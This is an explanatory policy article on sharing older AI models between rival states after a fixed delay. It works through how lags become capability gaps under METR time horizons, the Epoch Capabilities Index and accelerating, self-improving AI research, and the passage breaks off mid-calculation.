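# Sharing older AI models on a delay: fixed time lags, capability gaps and accelerating progress

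## What it means to share AI models after a delay

Delayed model sharing is a proposal for keeping rival AI powers in rough balance. The leader, the party with the most capable AI models, keeps its newest model to itself and gives each older one to the other party, the follower, after a set time. Under a one-year delay, the follower would receive in March 2028 what the leader had in March 2027. The follower would stay behind, but both sides would know by how much, at least in months. The frontier is the most capable model in existence at a given date, whether or not it has been released, and the public frontier is the most capable released model.

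*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, formalizes this idea. In its model, two states research AI over a series of periods. Research sometimes yields a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. The first state to make enough discoveries reaches a "transformative" AI that benefits it and hurts the other. The leader can offer a bargain in which the follower stops its own research and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the bargain, it ends for good and the race resumes. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology while they forgo nuclear weapons.

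Stafford and Trager argue that a deal based on money rather than technology would fail, because a leader far enough ahead would have no reason to keep paying, and the follower would foresee this and refuse. A follower that keeps receiving discoveries can still re-enter the race, which gives the leader a reason to honour the deal. According to the public abstract of *The IAEA Solution*, when the rewards of being first are high, such bargains can prevent a race only if the gap between rivals is neither too large nor too small.

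The draft leaves open how to count discoveries in the real world. It suggests that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or that the parties could choose technological milestones and disclose them on a schedule. But the draft's model measures the lag in discoveries, while a cut-off date sets it in days. The two are equivalent only while discoveries arrive at a steady rate, and most of the problems with a fixed delay arise when they don't.

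Sharing an AI model means handing over software, chiefly a very large file of numbers (the weights) that training produces. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that copying it is effectively free, so a leader that chose to share could let a follower catch up at once. But a state with 10,000 times less computing power can run 10,000 times fewer copies of the model, which is why their proposed joint laboratory would also split computing power roughly equally. A sharing schedule alone guarantees a minimum quality for the follower's best model but doesn't increase the number of copies the follower can run.

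### Why a leader might agree or refuse

A leader might agree to share because a rival that sees itself losing is dangerous. Goldstein and Salib argue that a state falling behind in a race for decisive military technology has a strong incentive to attack before the other side's supremacy becomes permanent. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes the proponents of MAIM, a doctrine of deterrence by sabotage, as saying that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" and will act to disable the threatening project. Sharing also shrinks the prize for coming first. In the economic model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each laboratory's incentives favor coordination when every finding reaches every laboratory at once. That result applies only partly to a one-year delay, which would leave part of the prize in place.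 Sharing could also reduce theft, because a follower guaranteed older models on a set date would have less to gain from stealing them. It would still be tempted to steal the newest one. The US government accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, as the Associated Press reported in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

The reasons to refuse are at least as strong in current politics. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the developer of the Claude models, calls for the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It argues that a close rival would push companies to release models faster and with less safety work, and that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The second argument is about openly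 published weights, but it applies equally to weights that one government gives another. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) adds another reason for caution. In its model, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it catches up, so helping it catch up could bring that use forward. The follower may also doubt what it is getting. Goldstein and Salib ask what would stop a state from building a better model in secret and sharing an inferior one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Fox News about AI commitments in general: "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

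No states have publicly made an agreement of this kind, and in 2026 the US and Chinese governments were moving away from sharing models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a de facto American licensing regime, in which officials use export controls to decide which models reach the public, and a similar Chinese move to close the most capable models. Cheung and Wang expect China to release basic capabilities freely and confine the most sensitive models to domestic use (*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" for AI, but according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), China's record of the meeting adds little detail.

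### Lag, gap and pace

The scheduled lag is the calendar time after which an agreement requires the leader to share a model. The unaided lag is how far behind the leader the follower would be, in calendar time, without such sharing, relying on its own research, published work and whatever it could buy or steal. A schedule improves the follower's best model only if the scheduled lag is shorter than the unaided lag.

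That condition may not be met. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. If the follower could stay that close unaided, a 12-month schedule would give it only models it had already overtaken. Anthropic puts the American lead over Chinese laboratories at "at least several months", while leading Chinese AI founders, according to Cheung and Wang, put their country roughly two years behind. If the founders are right, a 12-month schedule would halve the lag. These estimates compare different things, but their spread shows that the parties might disagree about the current lag before they even discussed the length of the delay.

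Unlike either kind of lag, the capability gap measures ability. It is the difference, in a stated unit, between what the two parties' best models can do on the same date. The pace of progress is how much frontier capability, measured in that same unit, rises per unit of time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a formal model of restraint between AI rivals, uses separate symbols for the gap and for the follower's lag in months. In that model, a lead gives the leader time to respond, because the follower has to catch up before it can pull ahead.

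If a second car sets out ten minutes after the first and copies its speed at every point along the same road, it stays ten minutes behind, but the distance between them depends on how fast they are going. When both are travelling at 30 kilometres an hour, they are 5 kilometres apart, and at 120 kilometres an hour they are 20 kilometres apart. Similarly, when AI models are shared after a fixed lag, the capability gap is whatever the leader has gained during that lag.

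### Two yardsticks for capability

Roads come with kilometres. For AI, researchers have had to construct a unit, and two of their attempts are in wide use.

The first is the time horizon, from the non-profit evaluator METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For the other tasks, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve for the model's chance of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR expects a model with a two-hour horizon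 to succeed about half the time on a self-contained task that takes a skilled newcomer two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model can work alone.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates put the doubling time nearer four months. By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the tasks, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November with far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

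The second yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. A benchmark, a standard test for AI models, stops being informative once the best models score close to 100%, so no single test can follow progress for long. Epoch AI therefore stitches many of them together, 41 in the version that Epoch AI's *Overview* describes. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current form. From all the scores at once, a statistical procedure estimates each model's capability $C$, each benchmark's difficulty $D$, and a slope $\alpha$ for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability:

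$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The model's ECI is its value of $C$ after rescaling. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point has no meaning outside the index, but differences in ECI can be converted into differences in expected benchmark scores. An increase from 140 to 150 raises a model's expected score from 39% to 59% on the benchmark WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has about the same difficulty but a steeper slope.

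A gap in time horizons is easiest to state as a ratio (for example, one model handles tasks four times as long as the other), and a gap in ECI as a number of points. The four-month lag of open-weight models corresponded to an average gap of 8 points. Epoch AI compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. New models arrive in jumps, so a single pair is limited evidence, but a given number of points does not seem to correspond to a fixed number of months.

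### When the clock starts

An agreement to share a model "after one year" must specify which event starts the year. A developer finishes training a model, its staff start to use it, and the public gets it later, sometimes much later. Epoch AI's table lists o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, nearly four months later. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, and two governments could argue for a long time over whether that was a release. Epoch AI's table also lists AI co-mathematician, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, as published in May 2026 but unreleased. If the delay runs from release, it might never start for such a system. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in November 2024, six months after the original, and an agreement would also have to settle whether an update like this starts its own delay.

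Suppose the leader finishes training a model on 1 December 2026, puts it to internal use on 1 January 2027 and releases it on 1 May 2027. A 12-month lag then has three possible meanings:

| The clock starts at | The follower receives the model on | Delay since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | 1 December 2027 | 11 months |
| First internal use | 1 January 2028 | 12 months |
| Public release | 1 May 2028 | 16 months |

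If a company holds a model for four months before releasing it, the 12-month lag counted from release is actually a 16-month lag. When the time horizon doubles every four months, those extra months add another doubling to the gap, which a follower that watches only released models wouldn't see. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw results from models that Anthropic had not yet released, in a review of the company's internal data that ended in October 2026.

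If the delay is counted from a model's release, the leading developer can lengthen the real lag without breaking any promise by keeping the model in-house for longer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which two firms agree to develop AI at a reduced speed $g$, where full speed is 1. If one firm secretly returns to full speed and the other notices only after a time $L$, the cheating firm gains a lead of $L(1-g)$. With half speed and four months of concealment, that lead is two months of full-speed progress. The paper's proposed remedy is to make the capabilities of undeployed models public, which shortens $L$.

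If the delay ran from the end of training or from first internal use, the leader could no longer put off sharing a model by postponing its public release, but outsiders cannot observe either date without access to the developer's records. Anyone can observe a public release, which is probably why *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a forum proposal for spacing out new models, uses "the first public deployment" as its reference point. The parties would have to choose between a date that the follower can check for itself and one that the leader cannot easily postpone.

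Even if both sides trust the clock, it measures only time, not the gap in capability between their models. Under a calendar rule, the parties fix the lag in months and accept whatever capability gap the pace of progress produces. Under a fixed-gap rule, they fix the permitted gap in capability and let the lag vary. This leaves open whether the leader should promise a lag or a gap, and who should decide its size.

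## How a delay turns into a capability gap

Write $c(t)$ for frontier capability at time $t$ and $L$ for the scheduled lag. The gap is what the leader has gained during the lag:

$$G(t) = c(t) - c(t-L)$$

This assumes that the follower has nothing better of its own. If capability rises at a steady pace $r$, the gap is simply $G = rL$. At 12 ECI points a year, a 12-month lag gives a gap of 12 points and a six-month lag gives 6. The same formula also works backwards: to hold a chosen gap $g$, the parties need a lag of

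$$L = \frac{g}{r}$$

If capabilities rise by 12 points a year, parties that want a gap of 8 points would set the lag at eight months. They would have to cut the lag to four months if the rate rose to 24 points a year.

When the pace of progress varies, the gap is the lag multiplied by the average pace during that lag, so a change of pace alters the gap gradually. Suppose the lag is 12 months and the pace doubles on 1 January. By 1 April the gap has grown by a quarter, because three of the 12 months of progress between the two sides' models happened at the faster pace. The gap doesn't double until the following January. Progress at Anthropic may already have sped up by about this much. METR estimates that since October 2025 the company's models have improved on its version of the ECI at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is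 Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the whole frontier sped up by that factor, the lag would have to shrink to a little over six months to keep the gap that 12 months produced before.

### A one-year lag in doublings

If the frontier time horizon $H$ doubles every $d$ days, a lag of $L$ days contains $L/d$ doublings, and the leader's horizon exceeds the follower's by a factor of

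$$\frac{H(t)}{H(t-L)} = 2^{L/d}$$

To hold the leader's multiple at $m$, the parties would set the lag to $L = d \log_2 m$, where $d$ is the doubling time. A fourfold multiple, for example, corresponds to a lag of two doubling times.

Because the lag and the doubling time are now in the exponent, modest differences in $d$ produce large differences in the gap. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January 2026 and fitted the trend from three starting dates. Newsroom America gives a rounder doubling time of four months. Applied to a lag of 365 days, these figures give:

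| Period or source | Doubling time | Leader's multiple after a one-year lag | Lag that would hold a fourfold multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 | 13 months |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 | 8.6 months |
| Newsroom America | about 4 months | 8 | 8 months |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 | 5.8 months |

A one-year lag would leave the follower with a bit more than a quarter of the leader's horizon if the long-run trend continues, but about a seventeenth if the trend since 2024 continues.

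These figures are uncertain. The interval around the 130.8-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, so the multiple for a one-year lag could be anywhere from 4.8 to 10.6. METR gives no interval for the 88.6-day figure. The results also depend on the test tasks. On its older set of tasks, METR found a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, which gives a multiple of 4.6 for a one-year lag, rather than 6.9. Revising the tasks therefore raised the multiple by about half, even though the models were mostly the same. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the rest.

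More recent estimates are broadly similar. A chart by Poleg, which uses a later METR results file with 26 models and runs to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that shifts every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the conversion of a lag into a multiple, because it cancels out of the ratio. But even a 10% change in the doubling time matters, because the multiple depends on it exponentially. With a doubling time of 3.6 months instead of 4, a one-year lag corresponds to a factor of 10 instead of 8.

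It is less clear how far these multiples apply to ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI uses AI internally. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could complete there with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, a follower with year-old models would be less far behind in practice than the table suggests. On some work it might not be behind at all, because a lag of any length creates no gap on tasks that the newest model still fails. For example, Newsroom America reports that models in METR's November 2026 update had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

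### What a one-year lag was worth in the past

All of these multiples come from smooth curves, but actual models have improved much less evenly, as the ECI shows. The table below compares the best public model on each of six dates with the best one a year earlier.

| Date | Best model and its ECI | Best model a year earlier | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus, 126.9 | GPT-4, 125.8 | 1 |
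| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | GPT-4, 126.0 | 4 |
| December 2024 | o1, 142.7 | GPT-4, 125.8 | 17 |
| June 2025 | o3, 147.3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 17 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | o3, 147.3 | 12 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 167 | GPT-5, 150 | 17 |

If a one-year delay had been in force throughout this period, the follower would have been almost level with the leader in March 2024 and 17 points behind by December, even though both sides kept to the same agreement. The follower's best model would have been GPT-4 on both dates. The frontier barely moved for a year after GPT-4, then rose steeply, especially with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers).

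Going by the point estimates, the same promise became more than ten times as valuable to the leader in nine months. That ratio is uncertain because the 1-point gap is too small to measure. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's score at 125.96, with an interval from 121.5 to 134.0, so the true gap in March 2024 could have been several points or nothing. Scores also change between editions of the data, and the table combines several editions. For instance, GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 in Epoch AI's older edition to 153.7 in the newer one, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 152.9 to 150.9. But these shifts are far too small to explain a 17-point gap.

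The gap was steadier from December 2024 onwards, when a one-year lag meant a difference of 12 to 17 points at every date in the table. Parties that had signed an agreement then would have got roughly what they expected, at least on this measure. The danger is extrapolating from a year of slow progress to a year of fast progress, or the reverse.

Short lags convert into capability gaps even less reliably. Open-weight models lag by an average of four months, or 8 points, which suggests a pace of 24 points a year, yet the frontier gained only 12 in the year to April 2026. Jumps between models explain part of the difference. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 151.6. The closed frontier had passed that level five months earlier, when Gemini 3 Pro raised it from about 150 to 153.5. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6, the gap was almost 8 points, although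 the closed frontier had gained only 6 since Gemini 3 Pro. The other 2 points were the difference between Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

A schedule would add jumps on the follower's side, because the gap widens on the day the leader releases a better model and narrows on the day an older one reaches the follower. The time horizons for February 2026 show how much can happen in a month. Suppose that a one-year lag had been running from public release:

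- At the start of the month, the leader's best model was GPT-5.2, with a horizon of about six hours. The follower's was o1, with 40 minutes. The leader's multiple was 9.
- On 5 February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, and the multiple rose to 18.
- On 24 February the follower would have received Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by then a year old, with a horizon of one hour. The multiple fell to 12.

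If inspectors had checked this agreement once a month, their finding would have depended heavily on the day they chose. They would also have had trouble measuring the gap. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Even if the older model's figure of one hour were exact, the newer model's figure at the end of the month could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 times as long.

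### Ratios and differences

Suppose that progress really is steady, with a doubling every four months and a one-year lag. One day the leader's best model has a horizon of eight hours and the follower's has one hour. A year later the leader is at 64 hours and the follower at eight. The leader's horizon is still eight times as long, but the difference has grown from 7 hours to 56. In general, the difference is

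$$H(t) - H(t-L) = H(t)\left(1 - 2^{-L/d}\right)$$

The term in brackets is constant (here seven eighths), while $H(t)$ keeps growing. So one side could say that the gap had stayed constant and the other that it had grown eightfold, and both would be right. An agreement that promised "a constant gap" without naming the unit would invite this dispute.

The ratio is not automatically the fairer choice. Under a fixed lag, the leader reaches every level of ability exactly $L$ before the follower does, but the set of tasks that only the leader can do in the meantime changes. In the first year of the example, these tasks take a person between one and eight hours, about a working day at most. In the second, they take between eight and 64 hours, or up to a week and a half of work. A follower worried about what the leader could do to it would have reason to care about that change, even though the ratio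 stayed the same.

Measured success rates raise the same problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A follower on a seven-month lag would have been using the March agents in October. The leader would have been ahead by 23 percentage points on the shorter tasks and 22 on the longer ones, so the gaps look about equal. As a ratio, the gap is clearly larger on the longer tasks, where the leader's success rate would have been 2.7 times the follower's, compared with 2 times on the shorter ones.

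Equal ratios between time horizons may not be equal steps in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to see how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a person. Difficulty is nearly constant between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the gap between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and o1, at 40 minutes, falls in that range. The tenfold lead that a one-year lag would have given at the end of 2024 may therefore have been a smaller lead in ability than a tenfold lead would be now.

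### The same equation in economics

Nelson and Phelps (1966) developed a version of this model in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* to explain why education pays in an economy where technology keeps changing. They noted that American farmers with more schooling tended to adopt new techniques earlier, while less educated farmers sensibly waited until their neighbours had tried them.

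Their first model has two levels of technology. The theoretical level $T(t)$ is what producers would use if every new technique spread instantly, and $A(t)$ is the level in actual use. Practice trails theory by a lag $w$, which is shorter where people are better educated:

$$A(t) = T(t-w)$$

If theory advances at a constant rate $\lambda$, practice advances at the same rate, and theory stays ahead by a factor of $e^{\lambda w}$. This is the earlier factor $2^{L/d}$, rewritten with $\lambda = \ln 2 / d$ and $w = L$. Nelson and Phelps concluded that education is worth more the faster technology moves, because each month cut from the lag then brings a bigger improvement. If technology stands still, a shorter lag brings nothing. Likewise, when AI progress speeds up, each month of delay in sharing models puts the follower further behind and protects more of the leader's advantage, so the two sides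 have more to fight over when they set or revise the schedule.

Nelson and Phelps thought their first model too simple. They found it unreasonable that the lag should stay the same however much profit was waiting in the techniques not yet adopted. In their second model, practice improves faster the further it is behind:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \Phi\,(T - A)$$

Here $\Phi$ measures how quickly producers learn, and it rises with education. In the long run the gap settles at

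$$\frac{T - A}{A} = \frac{\lambda}{\Phi}$$

So the gap still grows when progress speeds up, but by less than under a fixed lag. Suppose theory is twice as advanced as practice, the lag is 12 months, and the growth rate then doubles. With a fixed lag, theory ends up four times as advanced as practice. In the second model, it ends up three times as advanced, and the lag shrinks to about nine and a half months, because a larger backlog speeds up learning. A follower that learned from the leader in this way would have some protection against acceleration, unlike one that got better models only after a fixed delay.

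### When progress stalls

With no growth ($\lambda = 0$), the gap in the second model falls to zero. A fixed lag also closes the gap, and does so on a known date. If the leader makes its last advance in January 2027 and shares everything after 12 months, the follower catches up in January 2028. The 12-month delay still applies, but it no longer protects the leader's advantage. If the follower has more computing power, it can now run more copies of an equally good model, so the leader may even have fallen behind.

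The long period when GPT-4 led was a partial stall of this kind. METR estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the original March 2023 version and 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version, so a follower eight months behind would have been at almost no disadvantage. On METR's older set of tasks, however, the same two versions scored 5.4 and 8.5 minutes, which would make the leader's horizon 1.6 times the follower's. The intervals are wide in both cases, and it can be hard to tell from measurements like these whether progress has stalled.

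The size of the gap also depends on the measure. In November 2026 OpenAI published internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, taken after the first and largest stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, describes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge leap to GPT-6.2. On the ECI, however, GPT-5.2 is 28 points above GPT-4. Most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training, which these perplexity figures do not capture. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the perplexity graph is an artifact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it. Judged by perplexity alone, a fixed lag would have seemed almost harmless to the follower until late 2025, even though the follower was already far behind on the ECI.

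A leader can also pause development deliberately, for example to work on safety. If it pauses for three months under a 12-month lag and then resumes at its old pace, the gap shrinks by a quarter. The gap stays at that size for nine months after work resumes, then grows back to normal over the next three, as the follower receives models from the period of the pause. A leader that cared about its advantage would therefore have a reason not to pause, unless the agreement also paused the countdown to sharing its models.

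If a leader promises only to keep the capability gap $g$ constant, instead of the lag, then the lag $L = g/r$ grows without limit as the pace of progress $r$ falls towards zero. If progress stopped completely, the leader would never have to share its last model.

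## What automated AI research would do to a one-year lag

Progress could keep accelerating if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. The simplest case is a single speedup to $m$ times the old pace. A one-year lag would then contain $m$ years of progress at the old pace, and parties that wanted to keep the old gap would have to cut the lag to $12/m$ months. If the gap is measured as the ratio of the leader's time horizon to the follower's, the speedup raises that ratio to the power $m$. For example, when time horizons double every four months, a one-year lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 8. At twice that pace the factor is $8^2 = 64$, and at four times the pace it is $8^4 = 4{,}096$.

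Here $m$ is the speed-up in overall progress, which is smaller than the speed-up in research work. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, explains that progress also depends on computing power and data, which faster research does not supply, and that researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic met a similar limit when Claude began writing more of the company's code and human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, the rule that the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole runs only about 1.8 times as fast.

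Those numbers are close to what METR found at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that employees who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Self-ratings are a weak measure, so the match may be a coincidence. But a claim that researchers are 12 times as productive clearly doesn't mean that a one-year lag now contains 12 years of progress.

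### Shorter and shorter doublings

A single jump in pace is the mild case. If better AI systems do better research, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Let the first doubling of the frontier time horizon take four months and each later doubling 10% less time than the one before: 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. The first $n$ doublings take

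$$4\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 40\,(1 - 0.9^{\,n}) \text{ months}$$

The total stays below 40 months however large $n$ becomes. Infinitely many doublings would fit into that time, and a graph of capability would turn vertical at month 40.

| Months since the start | Length of the next doubling | One-year lag, in doublings | Leader's multiple | Lag that would hold the gap at 3 doublings |
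|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.8 months | 3.4 | 10 | 10.4 months |
| 24 | 1.6 months | 5.3 | 40 | 5.9 months |
| 30 | 1 month | 7.5 | 180 | 3.7 months |
| 35 | 15 days | 11.6 | 3,100 | 1.9 months |
| 38 | 6 days | 18.5 | 360,000 | 3 weeks |

The last column follows a simple rule. Let $R$ be the time left until the curve turns vertical, and let $q$ be the length of each doubling as a fraction of the one before, here 0.9. The number of doublings inside a lag $L$ is

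$$D = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{R + L}{R}\right)}{\ln(1/q)}$$

Solving this for the lag that holds the gap at $g$ doublings gives

$$L = R\,(q^{-g} - 1)$$

The bracketed term is constant, about 0.37 for three doublings, so the lag must shrink in proportion to the time left to hold the gap steady.

A yearly review would not keep up with this. If the parties correctly set the lag at 10.4 months in month 12 and left it there until month 24, the leader's multiple would grow from 8 to 27. They would also struggle to tell which path they were on. Over the first year, a steady pace gives 3 doublings, a path on which each doubling is 5% shorter than the last gives 3.2, and the 10% path gives 3.4. The average doubling times for that year range from 108 to 122 days, all within METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023. Yet the 5% path reaches infinity in month 80 and the 10% path in month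 40, while the steady path never does.

### Why progress might feed on itself

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides the idea into three feedback loops, each with a built-in delay. In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, training data and other software, and the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model. In the second, AI systems design better chips, and manufacturers need many months to start producing them. In the third, AI and robots build more chips, and building a new factory takes years. Forethought expects the software loop to start first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the data they need to automate it.

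Automation would speed up progress at first. Whether the pace then goes on rising depends on how fast research gets harder. Let $r$ be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort put into it. Once AI systems do all the research, a doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce, because the same chips can now do twice as much. The next doubling needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last, from a workforce twice as large, so it takes

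$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r - 1}$$

times as long. If $r$ is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer.

Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.2 for $r$, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, almost the same as in the illustration, although these are doublings of software efficiency, not time horizons. At 3.6, each takes 39% less, and a projected path that began with a four-month doubling would reach infinity after about ten months, before any model from it could be shared under a one-year lag. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, so progress soon slows. The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the doublings would get shorter or longer.

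Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, lean towards shorter. They find that software in several fields has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which puts $r$ above 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a value of 1 in a rough calculation, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year. Forethought puts the chance that the software loop alone could sustain an acceleration at about 50%. The figure rises to about 75% with AI-designed chips and 90% with automated chip production as well, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation or war.

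### What would stop it

No real process could follow the illustrated path to the end. If the frontier horizon were 16 hours at the start, it would reach 14 million hours by month 35, or about 7,000 years of full-time work by one person. Long before that, the time it takes to train a model would limit the pace of progress. In month 35 the horizon doubles in 15 days, while a training run takes three months. Eth and Davidson think developers could partly avoid this limit, because more efficient algorithms also shorten training runs, and some improvements need no new run at all.

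Training time would also disrupt a sharing schedule, because a lag shorter than the interval between new models cannot keep the gap constant. Holding the gap at three doublings in month 35 requires a lag of 1.9 months. If the leader finished a new model only every three months, it would have to share its best one before the next was ready, and the two sides would have equally capable models until then.

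Computing power is a second limit, because researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments on chips. With a fixed stock of chips, a much larger workforce of AI researchers would mostly be waiting for results. Some algorithms also pay off only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues write an extreme version of this as

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computing power for training. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, better algorithms achieve nothing until the developer has more chips.

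AI may also be good at improving some parts of a system and poor at others. If two steps of a training process each use half the computing power, and AI cuts one of them to almost none, the total only falls by about half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until it reaches a step that AI can't yet improve. Forethought describes a similar scenario, in which software progress accelerates sharply until efficiency has risen roughly a thousandfold, then gives way to slower growth driven by chips.

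Under a one-year lag, even a short spurt of faster progress would leave the follower much further behind for months. Suppose progress runs at ten times its old pace for three months and then returns to normal. By the end of the spurt, the follower is behind by 3.25 years of progress at the old pace, up from one year's worth. The gap stays at that size for nine months, then shrinks back to one year's worth over the next three as the models from the spurt reach the follower.

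Forethought also estimates that software progress might raise efficiency by about 12 powers of ten, or 40 doublings, before it met physical limits. It puts the theoretical top speed at about 100 times the recent pace, which would double effective computing power (the amount of computing adjusted for better software) every day or so instead of every three months. At that speed the leader would go through all 40 doublings in about six weeks. A follower on a one-year lag would receive none of this progress until more than ten months after the leader had reached the limit. It would then catch up within another six weeks, if the leader had made no further progress.

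That year might be long enough for the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one party to dominate all others. Cunningham and colleagues warn that during a rapid acceleration, even small differences in technical skill between AI developers could lead to large gaps in capability and power. The top speed is a theoretical bound, and Forethought says technical and human bottlenecks could keep the real maximum well below it. The follower's problem arises whenever the burst of progress is shorter than the lag, even if progress never reaches that bound.

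### Evidence that it has begun

Faster progress alone would not show that AI research had become self-accelerating, because a company can also speed up by buying more chips or hiring more people. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether progress would accelerate even if staff and computing power stopped growing. They multiply three numbers: the return to research, which is the $r$ of the earlier formula; the rise in research productivity for each extra ECI point; and the ECI points that a developer gains when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. With the values they use, the result is

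$$1 \times 0.09 \times 6.5 \approx 0.6$$

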